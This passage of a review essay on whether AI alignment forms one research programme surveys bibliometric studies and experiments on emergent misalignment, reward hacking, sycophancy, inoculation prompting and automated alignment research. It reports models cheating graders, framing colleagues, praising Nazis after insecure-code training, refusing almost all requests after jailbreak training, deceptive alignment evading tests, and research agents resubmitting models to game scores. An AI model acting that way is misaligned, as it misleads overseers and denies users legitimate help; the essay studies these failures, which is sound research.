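| Malicious use, such as political censorship | The operator has bad aims | Laws, outside audits and limits on access | The system may be doing just what its operator wants |
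| Harm to outsiders, as with Mark's recommender | The operator profits and others bear the cost | Taxes, liability or regulation | The operator has little reason to make repairs |
| Group failure | Systems that behave well alone interact badly | Rules for the interaction | Inspecting each system separately may reveal nothing |

One incident can involve several alignment problems, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Information that corrects an error might help a deceptive system, and training that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful to a censor.

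*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) gives evidence that alignment techniques are already used for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. People who assume that alignment is good by definition will find it hard even to describe this problem.

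Distinguishing failures also matters when developers combine safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a sample of alignment techniques in this way and recommends favouring techniques whose failures are largely uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. The analysis is exploratory, but the advice is sensible. Following it requires studying the techniques together.

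The table is therefore compatible with a unified programme, provided that nobody acts on the general term alone. Doctors call both bacterial and viral illnesses infections, and this does little harm because they identify the type of infection before prescribing antibiotics.

### Recommendations and the EU AI Act

Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Separate policy goals from technical targets. "Gradual disempowerment", for example, describes a future in which people slowly lose influence to AI. Someone who fears it might train models to flatter users less and correct them more. Someone else with the same fear might object that this lets AI companies override what users believe.
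2. Acknowledge disagreements about method. Research on takeover is more speculative than research on present harms, but claims about AI's effects on society are also more speculative than scores on narrow technical tests.
3. State which system is to be aligned and how to measure success. Major conferences should have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment.
4. Use qualified terms for stand-ins. Researchers who worry about superhuman systems often study the apparent preferences of current models instead, and could call this "preference alignment".
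5. Explain the differences to policymakers and the public.

The term suggested in the fourth recommendation is unfortunate because "preference alignment" already commonly refers to methods such as RLHF. The proposal for separate reviewers also has a drawback, since a specialist in factual accuracy may never ask whether a method for reducing hallucination would help a model evade oversight. That is the conflict Jha and colleagues want people to notice.

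Their best practical example, which supports the fifth recommendation, is the European Union's AI Act. The Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with appropriate technical tools, but its discussion of audits does not distinguish between the ideals. An audit for demographic bias might compare how a model treats different groups, while an audit for self-replication would test whether a model can copy itself onto other machines without help. A report on "alignment" could describe either, and a regulator who read about one might feel reassured about the other. A law could avoid this by naming the failures auditors should look for, and one agency could still oversee all the audits.

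### Good enough convergence

A more modest case for unification is that the ideals sometimes diverge but rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible than the claim that there is one ideal. They agree that filtering training data may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness without much loss of the abilities that users want. Evaluation by outside experts may likewise catch a system that works against human interests, a backdoor that a developer planted, or a product too unreliable to release.

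Jha and colleagues still reject the defence, for two reasons. They have found no positive argument in the published literature that the ideals are broadly complementary. Evaluations also differ so much that officials may commission the wrong one, such as a test for self-replication when their real concern is bias.

The worry about evaluations is weak because a clearer request would solve the problem without sacrificing one ideal for another. The point about missing arguments is fair, but the case for frequent conflict itself rests on a handful of examples, and the main one depends on a model having hidden goals.

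Bristow and colleagues supply part of the missing argument. They compare researchers who focus on social harms with those who focus on losing control of AI, and find that both groups worry about competitive pressure and limited accountability. Both also support many of the same policies and seem to fear that design flaws will become harder to reverse with time. Bristow and colleagues attribute part of the remaining quarrel to disagreement about how likely AI is to get out of control, as with the two developers and their training method. But the groups agree mostly about governance, and could still conflict sharply over particular technical changes, such as a new way to reduce hallucination.

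Jha and colleagues suggest two ways to investigate how often such conflicts occur. Researchers could measure how much methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities useful for scheming. They could also test whether models that know more about their own situation are better at deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

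## Studies of the research literature

Researchers in a single field usually write papers together, use one another's results and mean roughly the same things by their main terms. Several teams have checked whether this is true of alignment by counting papers, reading them closely or surveying experts.

Most quantitative studies of the literature compare AI safety with AI ethics. In these studies, safety covers problems such as loss of control, hidden goals and robustness, while ethics covers bias, accountability and harm from systems already in use. This division does not match the one between objective, preference and value alignment. Safety in this sense includes objective alignment and much of the work on RLHF, and researchers in both safety and ethics study values. A gap between safety and ethics is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the three kinds of alignment belong together.

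### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped which researchers write together. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics or security. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, keyword matching had wrongly included roughly half of the papers that should have been excluded. They therefore used a language model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts and remove any paper that was not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

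A paper that matches $s$ safety keywords and $e$ ethics keywords gets a score of $s/(s+e)$. Roytburg and Miller call a paper pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores anything in between. They found that 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Each author gets a score from their papers in the same way. Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which gave a network of 4,564 people.

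Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate, is measured here as the share of links that join two authors on the same side. That share would be about 50% if two sides of equal size mixed at random. The figures for the separate sides are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between the sides is counted once in the total but lowers the figure for both sides.

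Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, which are artificial networks that show what chance would produce. One keeps every link but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they connect to. The real network was significantly more divided than either.

They also report that a few people connect the two fields. Of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the calculation concerns authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile. However, the figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are random, so a few prolific people lie on most of the chains in this network, whoever is at the ends.

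The lengths of the chains are more informative. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so there is some separation between the two groups. But chains this short connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, which does not fit well with the idea of two close-knit camps.

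### What the keywords build in

Part of the 83.1% follows from how Roytburg and Miller assigned people to sides. By their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every link between the sides must therefore involve a mixed author. If the calculation put each mixed author on one side or the other, the three homophily figures fit together exactly. Roytburg and Miller describe the links within each side as joining people "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics, but mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

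There is also a circularity, because a joint paper links two authors and its keywords help determine which side each of them is on. Suppose Ana and Ben have two papers each, including one they wrote together that matches only safety keywords. That paper is half of each person's record, so they will often be put on the same side whatever their other papers are about. Assigning labels at random removes this connection from the comparison network but not from the real one, so the test cannot correct for it. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

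The choice of keywords also affects how papers are classified. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about explaining loan refusals to applicants could be classified differently because of one word.

### Who refers to whom

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) avoided the keyword problem by sorting papers according to their source. Its 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. Its 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

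A language model checked whether each paper referred to the other field. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never did. The model also rated each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields. The 95.4% of papers with low ratings on both scales were classed as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combined topics from both fields without discussing the other field's positions, 59 combined topics and discussed those positions, and 32 mainly attacked the other field's perspective.

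The division is clearly real, but these figures are less reliable than they look. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers, their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the two sets of judgements are not fully independent. The 95.4% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because most papers in any field do not discuss most neighbouring work. Researchers who find a faster way to detect tampered training data, for example, have little reason to discuss moral philosophy. A useful comparison would be how often specialists within safety engage with one another, such as those who study reward hacking and those who study the internal workings of networks.

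The two fields engage with each other more on some topics than on others, which is the most useful finding for the present question. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 31% of the papers that seriously engage with the other field, whether to build on it or criticise it, but in 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, the core of RLHF, shows a similar pattern. Robustness against attack shows the opposite pattern and is a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers and in none of the 91 that engage.

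Values are therefore the subject on which researchers in these fields both cooperate and disagree. Some papers use a safety method, such as reward modelling, to study whose values a system should follow. Others object that nobody can combine contested values into a single target. Much less of this work concerns objective alignment in the narrow sense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list mesa-optimization, which causes failures like the maze agent's, among the concerns that belong almost entirely to safety.

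### What the papers say they are aligning

Researchers can belong to the same field without writing together or citing one another, as long as they mean the same thing by its main terms. Reviewers who have looked for shared definitions in alignment papers have mostly not found them.

Dönmez and Falenska began with 37,260 English abstracts published from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords, including "alignment", "preferences" and "moral". They then used software to group these by topic and discarded the groups that were plainly about something else, such as medical text or computer code, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of these, 281 had a sociotechnical focus and dealt with text.

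The reviewers then checked this literature for the four things they want researchers to state: the target behaviour, the normative concept, the method and the theory. The most common label for the target was "underspecified", followed by safety, then by smaller groups such as cultural alignment and bias, and finally by many rarer targets, including humour and wordiness. Many papers treated values themselves as the target. Dönmez and Falenska consider this a confusion, because a value such as equality is a reason for wanting a behaviour, such as avoiding toxic language, and not a behaviour itself. A developer who names "human values" as the target has not yet specified how the system should behave. Researchers also disagree about what "values" refers to. Some papers used it for written principles, and others for people's ratings of answers, national profiles, or directions in a network's internal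 activity.

The annotators read only abstracts and were told to choose "underspecified" whenever the abstract did not clearly state a target, so some of these papers may well state one in the full text. Others may not need one. The largest group, with 75 papers, studies general methods for learning from preferences and optimising for them, and a better method could serve many targets. To that extent, the missing targets reflect a division of labour between people who develop methods and people who decide what to use them for. These shared methods are some support for a common programme.

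However, the tools do carry judgements. Dönmez and Falenska found that safety researchers often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit the new system's users. They recommend that anyone whose normative concept is just a record of preferences should either avoid the phrase "human values" or justify the step from preferences to values.

Smart and colleagues studied how research on value alignment treats values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 later ones that cited them, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in their place, a practice Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferentism. Only 9% based values on principles. Most of the papers (91%) did not indicate which group of people the values belonged to, and only 29 of the 94 reported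 how many people had supplied ratings, usually fewer than 100.

The sample exaggerates the reliance on preferences. All four starting papers, one of which introduced InstructGPT, are about learning from human feedback or closely related to it, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. The 79% is also approximate. Two annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but they would have agreed 68% of the time if each had answered no at random for four papers in five.

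Some of the researchers also left values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a paper in which Burns and colleagues write "No need to solve human values." Burns and colleagues assume that people can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe before settling the philosophy. They may be wrong, but they deliberately chose a strategy that relies on objective alignment coming first, and their reasoning is much like Christiano's for separating the problems. Counting such a paper among those that simply lack a definition of values makes a disagreement about strategy look like carelessness.

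Even researchers who define value alignment disagree about what it means. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers, screening most of them for an attempt to define value alignment, and found the definitions "diverse and often shallow". For example, some researchers define value alignment as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, while others define it through preferences among social norms.

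McKinlay and colleagues propose a broader definition of value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. The process expresses abstract values and puts them into practice in different settings, while managing the cognitive limits of both parties and balancing conflicting demands from different groups. This definition joins the technical and normative layers. But the reviewers excluded papers focused on governance from their full reading, so their review cannot show whether the institutional layer belongs to the same process.

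### What AI experts have heard of

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts which ideas they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship in Cambridge that also supported Field's project.

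The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it. The last three rows are ordinary machine learning concepts, for comparison.

| Concept | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems that are becoming more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
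| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples | 43% | 26% |
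| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Safety researchers knew the alignment concepts better than the other groups did, and knew the machine learning concepts slightly less well. Among the experts, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well. Field writes that only 21% had heard of it, which understates their knowledge.

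Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing this research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak ($r=-0.23$), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage about AI risk, their views barely changed.

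Experts can share a concern without knowing the terms for it. Most respondents to Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field did not ask about concepts from AI ethics, such as measures of fairness, so the survey did not test whether safety researchers are equally unfamiliar with them.

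### From separate communities to separate problems

The separation between safety and ethics in a map of co-authors could reflect a real difference between their problems or just custom, such as separate conferences, funders and training. Cardiologists and dentists seldom write papers together because they treat different parts of the body. Rival schools of psychotherapy may seldom write together either, although they treat the same patients. A map of co-authors would look similar in both cases.

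Roytburg and Miller describe long-running complaints that concern about extinction distracts people from present injustice, and that ethics researchers' recommendations are too general for engineers to use. But they think safety and ethics share enough themes that the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of topics supports this in part. Both fields, for example, study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data, though safety researchers measure the loss of performance and ethics researchers the loss of fairness. Both also worry about misleading benchmarks and opaque models. In these cases one group could plausibly use the other's results. Other topics have no obvious counterpart, such as ethics research on people's ability to appeal against automated decisions and safety research on collusion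 between AI agents. The separation therefore seems to come partly from custom and partly from differences between the problems they study, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship and deliberately avoided citations, which they consider a noisier sign of influence. Jha and colleagues, who divide alignment into three competing ideals, mistakenly cite the result as a high degree of "citation homophily". Researchers who never write together may still read each other's work closely, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their figures concern social and institutional separation and do not rule out an exchange of ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of references is better evidence on that point.

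Jha and colleagues' main objection does not depend on the mistake. They say that isolation between two bodies of research cannot show whether the ideals behind them are in tension, and that proposals to unify the research on this basis are premature. They are right about the inference, since researchers may ignore each other whether their aims conflict, coincide or are unrelated. But they also use the same finding to support separate pools of reviewers, because they think the clusters probably reflect different expertise. Roytburg and Miller want mixed review panels instead. The 83.1% figure cannot settle this disagreement, because it does not measure whether an outside reviewer would catch errors that a specialist misses.

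There is little direct evidence of conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model code the attitudes that the 163 less isolated papers took towards particular risks and remedies. It recorded support in 71% of cases, conditional support in 26% and opposition in only 1.4%. This suggests that researchers who engage with work outside their own field reject less of it than the public quarrel implies. However, nobody independently checked the coding, and researchers who agree that two risks are serious may still disagree about which to tackle first.

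Roytburg and Miller's plan for joining the fields has three parts:

1. Shared benchmarks. A model might have to resist attempts to make it break its rules and also treat different groups of people fairly.
2. Shared institutions. Conferences would hold joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together.
3. Combined methods. Ethics researchers could use safety's tools for inspecting networks to audit them for bias, and safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people affected help shape a system, to decide which values to supervise it by.

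The objection that it is premature is weakest against the benchmarks, because they can show whether the aims conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention research in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased language models against marginalised groups, and a proof that making machine learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A benchmark would expose such conflicts if it reported each result separately, but could hide them if it averaged the results into a single alignment score.

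The charge is stronger against the shared institutions, which would commit money and careers before anyone knows how much the problems overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously recommend joint work on particular problems. They leave open whether the communities should merge, since separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced synthesis might dilute.

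## Experiments on single models

Studies of the literature show how researchers divide up alignment, but experiments can show whether alignment failures are connected. An experimenter changes a model's training to cause or cure one failure, then measures the others. This can reveal a shared cause, where one change causes several failures, or a shared remedy, where one change reduces several. Either can exist without the other. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but removing a tumour doesn't treat the heart disease. Aspirin helps with headaches and sprained ankles, which have different causes.

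### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence for a shared cause is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other language models to answer coding requests with insecure code. The users in the training data had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the training data contained none of this.

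Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, one of secure code and one in which users requested the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither seemed to cause broad misconduct. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect of the original dataset was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

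The comparison suggests the code mattered less than what it implied about the assistant. One interpretation is that a language model can play many characters, and training shifts it towards whichever character best explains the examples. A helpful teacher might write insecure code on request, but someone who slips it to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, and a malicious character would also give bad medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that found features of a "misaligned persona" inside models and linked them to the effect, which gives this interpretation some direct support.

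If this is right, one internal change can produce both a technical fault, such as insecure code, and a moral one, such as praise for Nazis. That would connect objective and value alignment more closely than the conceptual arguments do.

### When cheating on code spreads

Betley and colleagues deliberately used bad training data. A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues was closer to how companies train models. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

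Nobody outside Anthropic could check this directly, because the tasks and the model are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment with public materials at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. The models had to solve competition programming problems, and the grading system had three loopholes.

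In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt did not mention the loopholes. Instead, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that described them. All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings. In the second, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

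The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues measured it with six tests adapted from the Anthropic study and averaged the results. The highest score in the version with documents was 12.8%, for a run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of that came from a single test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. The other five averaged just over 2%. A second run of the same model scored 10.0%, and the larger Olmo model scored about 6% in both runs.

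It is also unclear how much of this misconduct came from cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents about cheating raised the misconduct score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. The documents themselves may therefore have caused some of the misconduct. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model also became slightly more prone to misconduct in a comparison run where the loopholes were closed. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model behaved better on average than it had before.

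Learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but how much depends on the model and the training. *Countdown-Code* describes a test environment that separately records whether a model's answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct, so researchers can count the cheats exactly. Open models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed cheating. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

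MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the spread occurs because models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with being misaligned in general, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on the other traits of a misaligned character. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the spread as more like a habit, in which a model first exploits one weakness in its evaluation and then learns to pursue whatever an evaluator can be made to reward.

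These explanations lead to different predictions. A habit of chasing rewards should lead a model to cheat on other scored tasks, but not to praise Nazis in casual conversation. In the runs that Golechha and colleagues list as their most misaligned, the models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions at most 4.4% of the time. This is only weak support for the character explanation in these models, though that explanation fits the insecure-code experiment well.

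### Remedies that work only in some settings

If several failures come from one bad character, removing it in one setting might remove it everywhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by giving their cheating models ordinary RLHF safety training using chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misconduct fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task.

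Dubiński and colleagues examined several remedies more closely. They asked each model a standard set of questions, then repeated the questions with a cue from the bad training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
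| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The second row is the most worrying, because a developer who used only the standard questions would conclude that a little ordinary chat data had almost solved the problem. The third row is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Extra training on good examples left very little misconduct, though still more than in a model never trained on the insecure code. The last row corrects the original experiment, in which one of the two datasets intended to be harmless turned out not to be entirely harmless.

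Dubiński and colleagues think that a model can fit bad training data by changing its behaviour overall or by learning to behave badly when certain cues appear. The remedies mostly undo the overall change but leave some of the cued misbehaviour. When a cue appears, the model again misbehaves broadly, so what remains is more than a habit of writing insecure code.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, targets the supposed cause, which is the model's inference that it is playing a bad character. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, to weaken that inference. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced the spread of misconduct by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models.

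Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question asks for a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. But when a later test included the same instruction, these models did so nearly every time. Some models claimed to be Hitler even when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

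This does not show that Anthropic's version fails. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing before they answered, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions can help. In one experiment, where the inoculation instruction itself was the cue, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training without written reasoning and 3.1% of the time after training with it. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

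These results give mixed support to a unified programme. Failures with a common origin give specialists in coding, chat and ethics a good reason to share their findings. But a remedy can fail to carry over even from one setting to another, so finding no misconduct in chat does not show that the model can safely be allowed to run software.

### When one improvement makes something else worse

Ouyang and colleagues found that training InstructGPT on human preferences reduced toxicity but not bias. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, looked for such differences more systematically. They tested four open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, before and after training them on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public human preference data. After an initial round of imitation, the training used either a separate reward model or a method that learns from the preferences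 directly.

On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral acts, and their toxicity hardly changed. Their accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 25%, and they leaked private information 12% more. Their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, from under 40% of statements to over 80%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users, a failure known as sycophancy. This could also explain some of the improvement in ethics. The ethics test described 983 acts, all of them wrong, and asked whether each was against human morality, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, so the same model would get the worst possible score. A model that only became more likely to say yes could therefore appear both more ethical and more prejudiced.

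The study is still good evidence that training on general preferences doesn't automatically produce the values people would defend. It is weaker evidence about how today's models respond to such training, because the models studied were small and from 2023 or earlier, and developers now use more specialised data.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. It studied consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself, for example by giving the same answer when a question is worded differently. Such training needs few or no human labels. The researchers deliberately gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four failures, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

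The table shows how often each failure became less common across the seven methods. The last column gives the average change under the method that makes the model's internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue resemble its activity on the same prompt without the cue.

| Failure | Runs in which it fell | Average change under the internal method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | Down 55.2 percentage points |
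| Emergent misalignment | 72% | Down 17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% | Up 9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | Up 18.8 points |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani think the effects differed because sycophancy was the more stable behaviour. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, which the training could reinforce. Their reward hackers did many different things, such as guessing test cases or repeating the same question to raise a count.

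Stability is probably only part of the explanation. When Africa and Mani trained models on one of their own answers to each prompt, without choosing among several, reward hacking and emergent misalignment also tended to fall, but sycophancy did not rise. The methods that picked or revised answers seem to have caused the increase in sycophancy. The increase also depended on the starting model, averaging 19.8 points in Llama models not trained to follow instructions and close to zero in the versions that were.

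Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by steering, which means altering its internal activity as it answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tried five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and checked the effects on nine aspects of safety. Every method had substantial side effects. For example, steering models away from hallucination shifted their political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model, and nobody could have predicted the direction from the purpose of the change.

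A failure with a single name may also be several different failures. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) steered a Qwen model along an internal direction associated with giving in to users who are wrong. This changed the model's sycophancy 13 times as much as steering it along a direction for genuine agreement, and neither affected how much it praised users. Developers may therefore need one remedy for flattery and another for accepting false claims.

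### The ten-failure study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest recent test of remedies. AI agents did the research, which covered ten alignment failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, hiding uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, obeying instructions hidden in data, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

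For each failure, they picked an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor and receive a score. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

The score combined three to five tests. If a model's original score on a test is $b$ and its new score is $s$, then the method has achieved a share

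$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, for example, shares of 64% and 4% give $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.04} = 16\%$, whereas an ordinary average would give 34%. A method that failed to improve even one test scored zero. This rewarded methods that worked on every test of the failure.

The top method for every failure also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for final testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failure in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI system probed for it.

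Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one attempt and the agents' result was the best of about 150. Even so, the agents found effective remedies faster than people usually could.

The ten searches mostly produced separate remedies. Each search had its own tests, and the agents settled on different techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference training. For jailbreaks, the agents combined examples of safe answers with changes to the model's internal representation of refusal. The searches mainly shared a research procedure, though 74% of the methods also built training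 data from the model's own outputs.

Chen and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce several failures at once. In week-long runs on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, teams of 12 agents reduced all ten failures together. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

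A single training run can therefore reduce many failures. This supports a unified programme but doesn't establish a common cause, because the 2,400 examples could contain a separate small remedy for each of the ten failures. The agent also knew that it had to improve all ten, and the researchers rejected any dataset that made one of them significantly worse. They chose this rule partly because of Africa and Mani's finding.

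The two studies seem to disagree because consistency training can help one model and harm another with the same failure. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both forms of consistency training, which taught a small Gemma model to answer under pressure as it would in a neutral conversation. This works if the neutral answers are honest. Africa and Mani had made their models sycophantic beforehand, so even the neutral answers often contained the fault, and consistency training spread it.

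The ten-failure study also shows that a narrow test can be misleading. In one experiment, agents tried to make a model resist hidden instructions but received a score from only one test. They achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2.0% and minus 11.9% on two other tests of the same failure. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, and in the worst case it answered only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check on refusals detected these methods.

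Even the successful methods may have made the models less capable. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten of the main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers would have rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. They tested general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so they could have missed other losses.

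They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which companies routinely do. Agents can only work on failures that somebody knows how to measure. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training for its own reasons, might do well on all ten sets of tests.

The agents were supposed to fix reward hacking, but they did it themselves in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. The researchers did not report any method from these attempts as a success.

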